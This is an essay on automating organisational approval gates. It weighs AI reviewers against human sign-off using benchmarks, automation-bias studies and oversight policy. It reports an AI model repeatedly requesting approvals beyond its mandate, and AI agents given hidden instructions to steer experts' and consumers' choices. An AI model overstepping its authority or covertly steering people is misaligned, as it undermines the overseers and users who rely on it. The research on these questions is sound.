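People who know what a gate measures can improve the measured result without improving anything else. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software recognised the laboratory emissions test and switched to cleaner running until it was over, so the cars passed but polluted far more on the road.

Managers do milder versions of the same thing. Cooper and Edgett quote a technology chief whose company judged its business units by the share of revenue from new products. One unit began to count "anything requiring an engineering drawing" as new, which covered almost everything it sold. At a consumer-goods company, project teams set unrealistic sales targets to get their funding approved.

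Those teams were dealing with human managers, so requiring a human signature doesn't solve the problem. But a person can ask an unexpected question, or remember that the same team's last three forecasts were far too high. Software can also compare old forecasts with results, probably more thoroughly, but only if someone gives it the records. Applicants may also try to manipulate an automated reviewer, so its developers have to plan for deception as well as honest mistakes.

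The risk of automatic approval depends on how closely the test matches its purpose. If a building code requires a corridor 1.2 metres wide and a developer widens one only to get the permit, the occupants still get a wide corridor. It is much easier for a supplier to state on a questionnaire that it trains staff in data security without making its data any more secure. Automatic approval is therefore riskier for gates that rely on forecasts, self-assessments and written assurances than for gates that directly measure what the rule is meant to secure.

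### One mistake in every file

Software treats every file the same way, which makes it fair but also makes it repeat its mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 supplier files contain the same new defect, and ten reviewers get five of those files each. Each reviewer has a 40% chance of not knowing about the defect, in which case she misses all five. On average, 20 defective files get through. If one system with the same 40% chance of missing the defect reviews all 1,000 files, the average is also 20, but either none get through or all 50 do.

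Ten reviewers and an automated system can miss a defect equally often on average, but the reviewers are less likely to all miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss the defect is about one in 10,000, compared with 40% for the system. And when six reviewers find the defect and four don't, somebody is likely to notice the disagreement and warn the others. If the system misses it everywhere, there is no disagreement to notice. Real reviewers share training and checklists, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but they rarely overlap as completely as those of a single program.

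The repetition helps once someone discovers the mistake. Engineers can correct the system once, search its records for the defect and re-examine every affected file. If ten people had made the decisions, the company would have to find out who knew what and when. The total damage depends on how quickly someone finds the mistake and whether the company can still reverse the approvals.

The problem is greatest at busy gates and where many organisations use the same system. A sound business that one bank refuses by mistake can normally try another, but if every bank buys the same credit model, the next bank will make the same mistake.

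### Reviewers who no longer review

Many proposals for automatic approval keep a few people for the difficult cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the weakness of this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial process control. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who has to take over when something unusual happens. This takes more skill than before, but the operator now gets less practice.

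Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant have usually learned the job by hand, but their successors have not. A company that tries out automatic approval with experienced reviewers in reserve may therefore get good results that it can't repeat ten years later.

Doctors may lose some skill after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the drop.

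Reviewers at a company gate can lose most of their practice when a system takes over routine approvals. If five reviewers share 1,000 files a year, each sees 200. Once a system handles 95% of the files, each reviewer sees only ten, all of them unusual. Reviewers would then have little chance to learn what an ordinary file looks like, which is partly how they recognise a suspicious one.

The company can pay to keep its reviewers in practice, much as airlines send pilots to simulators. If each of the five reviewers also works through 40 ordinary files a year without seeing the system's answer, the company gives up 200 of the 950 reviews it had saved, about a fifth. It could instead keep one reviewer to handle all 50 difficult files, but it would then depend on that person's health and memory. Keeping reviewers in practice matters at gates where judging an exception takes years of experience,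 such as structural safety or the security of a new kind of software. It isn't worth the money at a gate where a rule engine adds up loans and compares the total with a cap, because anyone who can add could take over the check.

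## How well can AI systems carry out a gate review?

A company needs to know how often software reviews a file correctly before letting it approve anything. Canale tested this with DGF-Bench, a benchmark of 300 fictional software projects with known correct answers. DGF stands for "digital governance framework", Canale's term for a company's connected set of review gates.

The benchmark has 100 projects that buy software, 100 that connect existing systems and 100 that build something new. Each buying or connecting project has six gates and each building project has five, for a total of 1,700. The eight kinds of gate are: procurement, legal, compliance, security, IT, architecture, technical readiness, and a general gate that combines the earlier opinions with checks on budget and strategy.

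A program invents the facts of each project, such as the budget, the network design and the state of the contract, and uses them to fill in document templates. It can also leave evidence out or make it outdated or contradictory. An AI model acts as the reviewer at each gate, where it can open files, query simulated company systems and look up its mandate. It must choose among go, go with reservations, rework, suspension and refusal. At the general gate, the model receives its own earlier reviews, including any mistakes. The remaining gates still take place after a refusal, so that every project yields a full set of reviews.

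In September 2026, Canale ran the projects through Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. None of these was the strongest model available, so the best systems would probably score higher. One of the 900 runs failed because of a provider error, leaving 899 to score.

### Gates passed and projects completed

A review is a strict gate success only if it gives the correct outcome, list of defects, list of required actions, evidence, and statement of whether the approval was authorised. The evidence must consist of exact excerpts from records the model opened. Complete-route success requires a strict success at every gate of a project, so a model that passes four of a project's five gates scores 80% on strict gate success and zero on complete-route success.

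| Result in Canale's test | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct outcome | 100% | 98.1% | 95.2% |
| Strict gate success | 94.98% | 83.29% | 74.18% |
| Complete-route success | 76.92% | 42.33% | 24.67% |
| False approvals | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Projects passed in all three repeat runs | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Route scores are much lower than gate scores because one error at any gate fails the whole project. If a model gets 95% of gates right and its errors are independent, it will complete about 73% of six-gate projects and 77% of five-gate ones. Gemini's route score of 77% is roughly what we would expect from its gate score.

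The ranking did not hold at every gate. Luna did better than Gemini on architecture (89.5% against 85.4%) and technical readiness (97% against 89%), but it passed only 33% of procurement gates, while Gemini passed 96%. A company that wants to automate one gate should look at the scores for that gate.

For the repeat runs, Canale picked 15 of the projects and had each model review them three more times, with the randomness setting at zero. Gemini passed 35 of its 45 runs, about the same share as before, but only nine projects passed every time. Five others passed on some runs and failed on others. One misquoted record is enough to fail a run, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the decision changed. The repeat runs produced no false approvals.

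### Wrong decisions and faulty records

Gemini chose the right outcome at all 1,694 of its scored gates. All 85 of its failures were in the evidence alone, as were 221 of Luna's 284 failures and 338 of DeepSeek's 439.

Some of these failures are trivial. In one project, Gemini detected that a required gateway between two systems was missing and that the response time was 55 milliseconds against a target of 20. It correctly sent the project back for rework. But its excerpt from the record gave two fields in reverse order, so the review counted as a failure.

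Canale later re-scored the evidence failures, accepting correct values from a single record even if their order or number format differed. Gemini's gate score rose to 99.1% and its route score to 95.0%. The other two models gained much less, with gate scores rising to 85.5% for Luna and 77.2% for DeepSeek. Some of the excerpts that still failed left out the deciding field or combined values from different records. Others were genuine rows from a supplier table, which the scorer rejected because it accepted only one kind of source.

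These errors matter because a rejected supplier may ask for the reason, and an auditor who finds a misquoted record has to redo that part of the review. The problem looks fixable, though. Canale suggests having a separate program copy the values and their locations into the record, so that the model never has to reproduce them.

Wrong outcomes are more serious. Luna produced 32 and DeepSeek produced 81, but only one in each group was a false approval. The rest either stopped a project that should have gone ahead or chose the wrong kind of stop or go, such as rework instead of refusal.

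Luna's false approval came at a legal gate, where it approved a project that had no agreement on handling personal data. A rule that checks for required documents could have caught this. DeepSeek's false approval came at a gate where overlapping network addresses required a refusal. The model had not finished its review when the benchmark forced it to submit a final answer, and it submitted a placeholder "go". A system that treats an unfinished review as a failure, or escalates it to a person, would have blocked that approval.

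Gemini's record of no false approvals is good, but it can't rule out a low rate of them. If 800 of its gates required a stop, for example, a system that wrongly approves one such gate in 270 would still have about a 5% chance of making no false approvals. An error rate of one in 270 may be acceptable for routine purchases but far too high for fire exits.

The clean record is also partly due to a tool that checked the model's authority each time it submitted a request to accept a defect under its mandate. According to Canale, the tool rejected 466 of Gemini's 864 requests and 40 of Luna's 394. So the model with the best decisions also made the most requests for approvals it wasn't entitled to. A company that relied on the model to stay within its mandate could have had a very different result.

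The models also differed in how readily they accepted risk. At 391 gates where the mandate allowed all three to accept a defect, Gemini did so every time, Luna 347 times and DeepSeek 201 times. The benchmark counts either choice as correct. A company that switched models could therefore change how often defects pass its gates without changing its policy.

### Why a plain rule program passed every gate

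Canale also ran an ordinary program with no language model in it. It passed all 1,700 gates and completed all 300 projects.

Simple software performs perfectly on the benchmark because every project comes with a reliable table of facts, and the company's policies come as rules that a computer can run. In one project, for example, the table lists the operating instructions as "draft", and a rule turns that value into a defect and a required action. The language models had the same table and rules, so the benchmark mostly measures how faithfully they carry out this calculation.

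A language model therefore adds cost and mistakes where a company already has its facts in fields and its criteria as conditions. It might be more useful earlier in the review, for finding the facts in contracts and test reports or judging whether support terms are "adequate". DGF-Bench can't show how well models do that, because they could always consult the table. Canale proposes a further experiment that would separately vary whether the facts come in a table or only in documents, and whether the policy comes as runnable rules or as prose.

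The perfect score also doesn't show that the rules were sensible. The same rules produced both the policies and the right answers, so a risk that Canale, the only author, overlooked would be missing from both. No human reviewers worked through the projects, so it is impossible to tell whether Gemini's 95% is better or worse than a competent department would manage.

These invented projects also leave out the pressure that real project sponsors put on reviewers, and models differ in how they respond to it. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models on 30 management scenarios and found that some challenged a manager's flawed instructions while others followed them.

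### When the deciding fact is not in the file

Some reviews are impossible for any reviewer, however capable. Canale proves this with two cases that are identical in everything the reviewer may see, but for which the rules accept no outcome as correct for both. The reviewer can't tell the cases apart, and so cannot be sure of deciding both correctly.

A reviewer who sees the same material in both cases must give each answer with the same probability in both, even if she decides partly at random. To be certain of getting both cases right, she would always have to choose an answer that is in both V(x₁) and V(x₂), but the sets don't overlap. If only approval is right in the first case and she approves with probability p, she is right in that case with probability p and in the second with probability at most 1 − p.

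Canale found two versions of a project in the benchmark's files, each with 26 Word documents containing exactly the same text. The versions differ only in whether the company has completed its background checks on the supplier, which is recorded in a separate data table. The right answer is "go" for one version and "rework" for the other. Anyone who reads only the Word documents, whether a model or an experienced lawyer, will get at least one version wrong some of the time.

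An accuracy score can hide this problem. Suppose the company has completed the checks for 95 of 100 suppliers. A reviewer who can't see the table and always approves is right 95% of the time, but she stops none of the five suppliers the gate should stop.

The company can give the reviewer the table, or it can change the rules so that "ask for the missing information" counts as a correct answer. A better model won't help. People often work around the problem by phoning a colleague or remembering the supplier from last year, so they use information that isn't in the official file. If the company replaces them with software that reads only the file, it loses that information and may wrongly blame the software's judgement for the resulting mistakes.

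### Finding facts in real documents

Researchers can rarely test AI on real gate files because companies keep them confidential. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) therefore tested AI agents for a German security audit on a case study from the country's Federal Office for Information Security. Contracts, building rules and company accounts are easier to obtain, and studies using them come closer to the work DGF-Bench leaves out.

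In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), who work at Fujitsu, tested a version of the arrangement that Canale recommends, in which a model finds the facts and a program applies the rules. They used five non-disclosure agreements and 95 guidelines from a company's playbook, such as one on the deadline for confirming spoken disclosures in writing. Deciding whether each agreement complied with each guideline made 475 decisions, and the company's lawyers verified the answers to all of them.

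When GPT-4.1 read the guideline and the contract and decided whether a clause broke the rule, it was right 75.8% of the time. In PolicyGuard, the same model answered only narrow questions, such as whether the deadline was ten days or less, and a program used the answers to decide whether the clause broke the rule. This raised accuracy to 93.4%.

Both figures overstate performance because most of the decisions were "complies". Calling everything compliant would score 86.5% according to the researchers' results table, although their text puts the compliant share at about 70%. They therefore also report a score that combines the share of breaches a system caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. PolicyGuard scored 74 out of 100 on this measure and the unaided model scored 42, so even the better system made many mistakes about the clauses that mattered most.

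About half of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from clearer guidelines. When Malik and colleagues gave the model a clearer statement of each rule alongside the original, the share of its own decisions that were correct rose from 76.1% to 84.4%. In *Buildrix* (2026), which tests agents on building-engineering work rather than on reviews, a clear, structured request had an even larger effect, raising the mean score from 27 to 75. A company disappointed with an AI reviewer might do well to rewrite its criteria before buying a better model.

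The rule program also made the answers more consistent. PolicyGuard gave the same answer in all ten repeat runs on 97% of decisions. But its lead in accuracy may not last. In a smaller comparison, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 got 85.0% right working directly from the guidelines, close to the 87.1% PolicyGuard got with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Before a rule engine can check a building rule, someone has to turn the rule's words into measurements. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a parking space must be 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. The architect's digital model may store an outdated width or show the space only as painted lines, and a column may stick out into the space. The paper lists four reasonable ways of measuring the space, but none of them handles the column.

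The team, at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, had AI agents write programs to check buildings instead of having the agents check the buildings directly. For each of ten requirements, experts set out the rule's logic and labelled the parts of a sample building. One agent planned the program, another wrote it and a third tested it against the experts' labels, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers then tried the programs on a second set of labelled building parts, 270 in all.

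With GPT-5.5, the finished programs agreed with the experts on 97.6% of the parts. A much cheaper open model reached 95.4%, and a small one that ran on a single desktop machine reached only 55.6%. These scores may be slightly high, because the researchers used the best version of the program that each run produced. A program could also return "manual check", which sends the case to a person. For instance, the experts wanted someone to look at a parking space ten metres long, because it is probably a drawing error.

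In this arrangement, the AI finishes its work before any applicant submits a plan, so engineers can test the program first. But the program contains hundreds of lines of geometry code, which the official who understands the rule usually can't read. Anand and colleagues also didn't include the experts' preparation in their costs, and they covered only ten of the country's thousands of requirements.

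### False alarms

Some models report a problem in almost every file. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) took the accounts of 43 large American companies and made copies that each contained one numerical error, such as a net income figure that differs between two statements. The main test used 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 with an error. Nine of the 14 models that completed it reported errors in 95–100% of the clean accounts.

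The instructions probably contributed to the false alarms. They included a checklist of sums to verify, but the accounts showed only some of the items in each total, so a model that added up the visible items would find a discrepancy where there was none. One model raised no false alarms. It found all 62 errors when the altered figures kept their odd decimals, and 79% when Panda rounded them as real accounts do. The decimals had evidently made some of the errors easier to find, so a test that uses planted defects can overstate a reviewer's ability.

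Panda's rule program did far worse than Canale's. When it checked 15 relationships between the figures, it raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of the errors in the full collection. When it checked 30, it caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts. Some of the added rules held only for complete accounts. One assumed that a company's only investment was its spending on equipment, so it failed whenever the company had bought another business. A perfect rule program needs complete facts as well as correct rules, and DGF-Bench supplied both.

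Construction reviews also produce many false alarms. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 196 tasks on documents from public building projects, in which experts had planted realistic mistakes. The agents did well at some clerical checks. GPT-5.4 scored 97.6 out of 100 at comparing a drawing set's index with the titles on the sheets.

The task closest to a gate review was judging whether a contractor's submission complied with the drawings and specifications. The best of the four models scored 23.1 over 36 of these tasks. The agents reported too many problems, including many that weren't real, and often failed to pick out the departures that a professional reviewer would consider worth raising. The low score may also reflect the marking, since an automatic scorer compares each answer with a fixed key, while experts can reasonably disagree about such judgements.

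The agents often failed because they never found the right page. Tools that extract the text and layout of drawings raised the average score on technical questions about details by 32 points, though most of the researchers work for the company that makes those tools. Some errors in the drawings could be found only by looking at the drawing itself, such as a label that pointed to the wrong part, and the models averaged 5 out of 100 on ten tasks of that kind. If the software can't read a fact in the file, the effect is much the same as if the fact had been left out. The models tested were from early 2026, and newer ones may read drawings better.

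Security reviews show a similar gap between clerical checks and judgement. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026), models applied a checklist to the files that tell a computer how to build and test software. Agreement was 91% on whether the files were sensibly divided into parts, but 55% on security, where the answer depends more on context.

### How people do on the same files

Few of these studies asked people to do the same work as the AI systems. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) did, using 50 law-firm invoices, some real and some invented to be realistic. Reviewers had to approve or dispute each invoice under a client's billing rules, which, for example, forbid charging for clerical work. A panel of nine experienced reviewers set the correct answers.

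The two best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 92%, and the weakest of the six scored 82%. Experienced lawyers scored 72%, newer lawyers 70% and billing specialists without a law degree 68%. People took 3 to 5 minutes per invoice, and the models 4 to 21 seconds. All six models are now old, so the gap could well be wider today.

The comparison favoured the software in several ways. The researchers work for Onit, which sells software to legal departments. They repeatedly adjusted the models' instructions to improve the results, while the people had one attempt. The lawyers also lacked the background they would normally have, such as what the case was about and what the client had agreed with the firm.

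Still, the 72% figure is a reason to doubt that human review is a reliable standard. The experts on the panel agreed well on which invoices to dispute but much less on why, so people may reach the same decision for different reasons.

Whitehouse and colleagues also asked the human reviewers whether they would dispute each invoice in practice, given considerations such as the relationship with the law firm. The reviewers changed about a fifth of the answers they had given when applying the billing rules strictly, and their average agreement with the expert panel rose from 72% to 78%.

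## Does a human signature catch the system's mistakes?

In the invoice study, the lawyers did their reviews without seeing the AI systems' answers. A manager who signs off a system's recommendation, by contrast, starts with an answer that is usually right and has to notice when it isn't. People often do this badly, in large part because of how their employers arrange the work.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was nearly always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong instructions when reliable gauges contradicted them. These results show that automation bias exists, but they don't show how well a purchasing manager checks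 an AI system that gives reasons for its recommendations.

### Few mistakes to find

People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage x-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

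Some of those misses were slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found far fewer misses when volunteers could take back an answer they had just given. A gate could offer the same chance by holding each approval for a few minutes before it takes effect. This would help a manager who approved out of habit, but not one who never opened the file.

The more accurate the system is, the less reason a manager has to check it and the less reason her employer has to pay for the checking. Suppose one recommendation in 200 is wrong and a proper check takes 20 minutes. Even a manager who never misses a mistake will spend about 67 hours checking for each one she finds. Her employer sees the hours every week but the benefit perhaps once in two months, so it will be tempted to give her more files.

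### Seconds per signature

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with the diagnoses that Cigna accepted as grounds for it. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the refusal. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

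Patients sued in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had refused their claims without the individual medical review it owed them. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests and uses simple sorting rather than AI. It also said the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor might not need to if the mismatch settled the claim. In that case the rule decided the claim, and the doctor's signature added nothing. If some patients had good reasons that the diagnosis code didn't show, the doctor was supposed to catch those cases before signing but couldn't do so in 1.2 seconds.

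Time pressure is now extreme at companies that build AI, where people review less than 0.01% of what their internal AI agents do, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

### The price of disagreeing

A reviewer with plenty of time may still sign a recommendation she doubts, because overruling the system can expose her to more blame than agreeing with it. She shares the blame for accepting a wrong recommendation with the system, its vendor and whoever bought it, but she alone is blamed for overruling a correct one.

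Let p be the probability, in the signer's view, that the recommendation is wrong. Let A be the personal harm she faces if she signs a wrong recommendation, and R the personal harm if she overrules a right one. Overruling is better for her only when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × R, which means that p must exceed R / (A + R). If a mistaken overruling harms her four times as much as a mistaken agreement, she needs to be more than 80% sure that the recommendation is wrong. A company that minded both mistakes equally would want her to overrule whenever she was more than 50% sure. So if she is 70% sure, she signs a recommendation that the company would want her to overrule.

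Poland's job centres show how an employer can make it harder for staff to overrule a system. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes a system the centres used from 2014 to 2019. It sorted unemployed people into three groups by facts such as age, education and work history, and the group determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch reported that advisers changed fewer than one result in a hundred.

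A low rate of changes can also mean that a system is good. But advisers in Poland had reasons to leave a result unchanged whether or not it was right, so their agreement was little evidence that the system worked well.

Reviewers may also side with their employer against the people they are supposed to protect. The briefing reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system built to reduce discrimination, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, so by the override test they were not correcting the system's bias. They also tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

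### Seeing the answer first

A recommendation can change a reviewer's judgment as well as what she is willing to say. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

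Unlike those images, many gate decisions have no correct answer, such as whether a supplier's support terms are adequate or whether an unfinished recovery plan is an acceptable risk. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied choices of this kind in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), the trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite in their warning about human authorisation. The research came from Anthropic, which also makes the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions.

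Fifty professionals who estimate cause and effect from data worked with the agent Claude Code for about an hour. Each had to judge whether an advice programme had made farms at a fictional cooperative more productive, and then recommend expanding or ending it. The task involved four choices with two defensible options each. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists all four. For example, participants could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs, and they could assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme.

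For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, not alter the data, and switch to the other option if the data clearly favoured it. The participants didn't know about the coin flips.

The coin flip also split participants into two comparison groups for every choice, those whose agent favoured one option and those whose agent favoured the other. If the agents had no influence, both groups would make similar choices, and people would match their agent half the time. They matched it 86% of the time, and an option was 72 percentage points more popular among people whose agent favoured it.

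The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the preferences assigned for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This second analysis was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence. If it holds up, a gatekeeper who examines only the final recommendation will miss most of the agent's influence.

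Herdağdelen and colleagues found that 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Managers who have to write down their reasons for a decision may therefore present the system's reasons as their own.

It probably mattered whether the agent or the participant gave a view first. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

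The trial has several limits. It used one task with invented data, and its participants knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Their agent was also instructed to take a side, unlike an ordinary agent. But an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so ordinary agents also favour some options, and companies that use the same agent would tend to favour the same ones.

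Both options were defensible, so the participants made no mistake by agreeing. The agent seems to have prevented many mistakes. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the research, puts the share of analyses with serious flaws at 55% without AI and 6% with it. A manager who works with such an agent may therefore submit better analyses while making fewer of the judgements in them.

People also follow advice towards clearly worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants rated four options, one of them best by design, for everyday decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. AI advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions. In those decisions,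 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. The participants were ordinary consumers and the advisers were working against them, which is a harsher test than most companies' managers will face. Still, a company can't find out whether its review system misleads managers by asking them whether they find it helpful.

Expertise gives some protection, as the experienced radiologists showed, but not enough to rely on. In the Anthropic trial, neither experience nor distrust of AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a modest difference. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. An aid can do more harm to a skilled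 reader's performance because it may draw her attention away from something she would have found alone.

### Are people and AI together better than either alone?

Many companies keep the signature because they expect a person and a system together to outperform either one alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

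People and AI working together outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever was better alone by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. A company will therefore usually improve its decisions by giving its reviewers AI, but may make them worse by adding reviewers to a good AI system.

Whether combining people with AI improved results depended on which of the two was better alone. The combination produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. People who know birds can tell when the AI is wrong, but people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake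 reviews can't, so many of their corrections turn right answers into wrong ones.

These results suggest that signatures will add less as systems improve, at least at gates where the reviewer knows nothing the system doesn't, but they don't settle what will happen at any particular gate. Most of the experiments came before today's language models, and in most of them a person saw the AI's answer and then made the whole decision. Hardly any divided the work so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at. The averages also count all mistakes equally, although a false approval may do far more harm than a false refusal.

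A better division of work improved breast screening in MASAI, a Swedish trial reported by Hernström and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Digital Health*. For about half of the more than 105,000 women, software estimated the risk in each mammogram and sent most images to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. For the rest, two radiologists read every image without AI. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and took 44% fewer readings. The software directed the radiologists' attention, and a person still read every image. The trial shows that AI helped the radiologists, but no group relied on AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's results.

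An experiment with newer tools suggests that the reviewer's behaviour matters too. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took a company's data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. A company that judges its reviewers by files per day would therefore reward delegation over careful checking.

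### Green's objection to oversight rules

Requiring a human signature can do harm if the people signing often miss the system's mistakes. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) made this argument after examining 41 policies. Some prohibited decisions made entirely by software, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them assume people can provide the required oversight, though the evidence shows they mostly can't.

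Green's second and more original point is that an oversight rule can legitimise a flawed system, because the agency can answer any complaint about errors by pointing to the official who checks for them. Suppose a benefits system gets 10% of cases wrong. If the agency assumes that officials will catch nine mistakes in ten, it can promise an error rate of 1%, which sounds acceptable. If they catch only two in ten, the real rate is 8%. The agency might never have bought the system if it had first measured how many mistakes officials catch.

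Green doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the officials, but would require agencies to show, before using a system, that it suits the decision and that experiments support the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review and approve the case for the system. The European Union briefing accepts much of this and warns that relying on human operators as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems.

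The experiments support Green's first step at many gates, though MASAI shows that people can do useful work alongside AI when someone has designed and tested the arrangement. The second step is harder to prove because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected without a human check to reassure it. A defender of oversight rules could argue that a weak check is better than none when the system is going into use anyway, but this argument fails if the agency adopts the system because of the check.

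### When review helps

The most direct remedy is to have the reviewer judge the file before she sees the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that lets reviewers choose their own screen may end up with one that leads them to accept more wrong recommendations.

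Judging first takes as long as a full review, so the company loses the time the system was meant to save. It can reserve the method for the largest purchases and a random sample of the rest. For judgement calls, a quicker option is to have the system make the best case for each side, or ask for the reviewer's view first. Anthropic's researchers suggest both ideas but didn't test them in the trial.

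She also needs information that didn't come from the system, in case its summary leaves something out. She could read the original documents or call one of the supplier's customers.

Explanations help when they make a mistake easier to see, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The European Union briefing cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described to them. Their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation.

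A second reviewer helps if she works independently. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 60% of mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. If the second sees the first one's signature and just adds her own, the company pays for two reviews that still miss 40%. Working separately also won't help much if both reviewers rely on the same misleading summary.

None of this works if reviewers have too little time or if disagreeing with the system makes trouble for them. A manager can reduce that trouble by asking reviewers to explain a sample of their agreements as well as their refusals, so that signing is no longer a sure way to avoid questions.

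### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

Airports run seeded-flaw tests on their security screeners with a technique called Threat Image Projection. While a screener watches x-rays of real bags, software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon. If the screener stops the bag, the software immediately reports that the weapon was a test image, and if not, it reports the miss. The tests give screeners practice and give the airport a record of how many of the inserted weapons each screener finds.

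To test whether a manager catches the review system's mistakes, a company must send her a defective file with a recommendation to approve it, and block the purchase order in case she signs. Removing the data agreement from a supplier's file isn't enough, because the system may notice and recommend refusal, in which case the company has tested only the system. The company should also send her some sound files with a recommendation to refuse.

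Even if the manager doesn't suspect a test, her score will probably overstate her usual vigilance, because planting flaws makes them more common and people catch a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are more common. Suppose 1,000 real files contain five wrong recommendations. If the company adds 20 files with planted ones, she meets a mistake in about one file in 41 instead of one in 200. If the company plants flaws all year, this is a benefit, because she can't tell which ones are real and has to stay alert to all of them. If it tests her only in March, the score doesn't show how vigilant she is the rest of the year.

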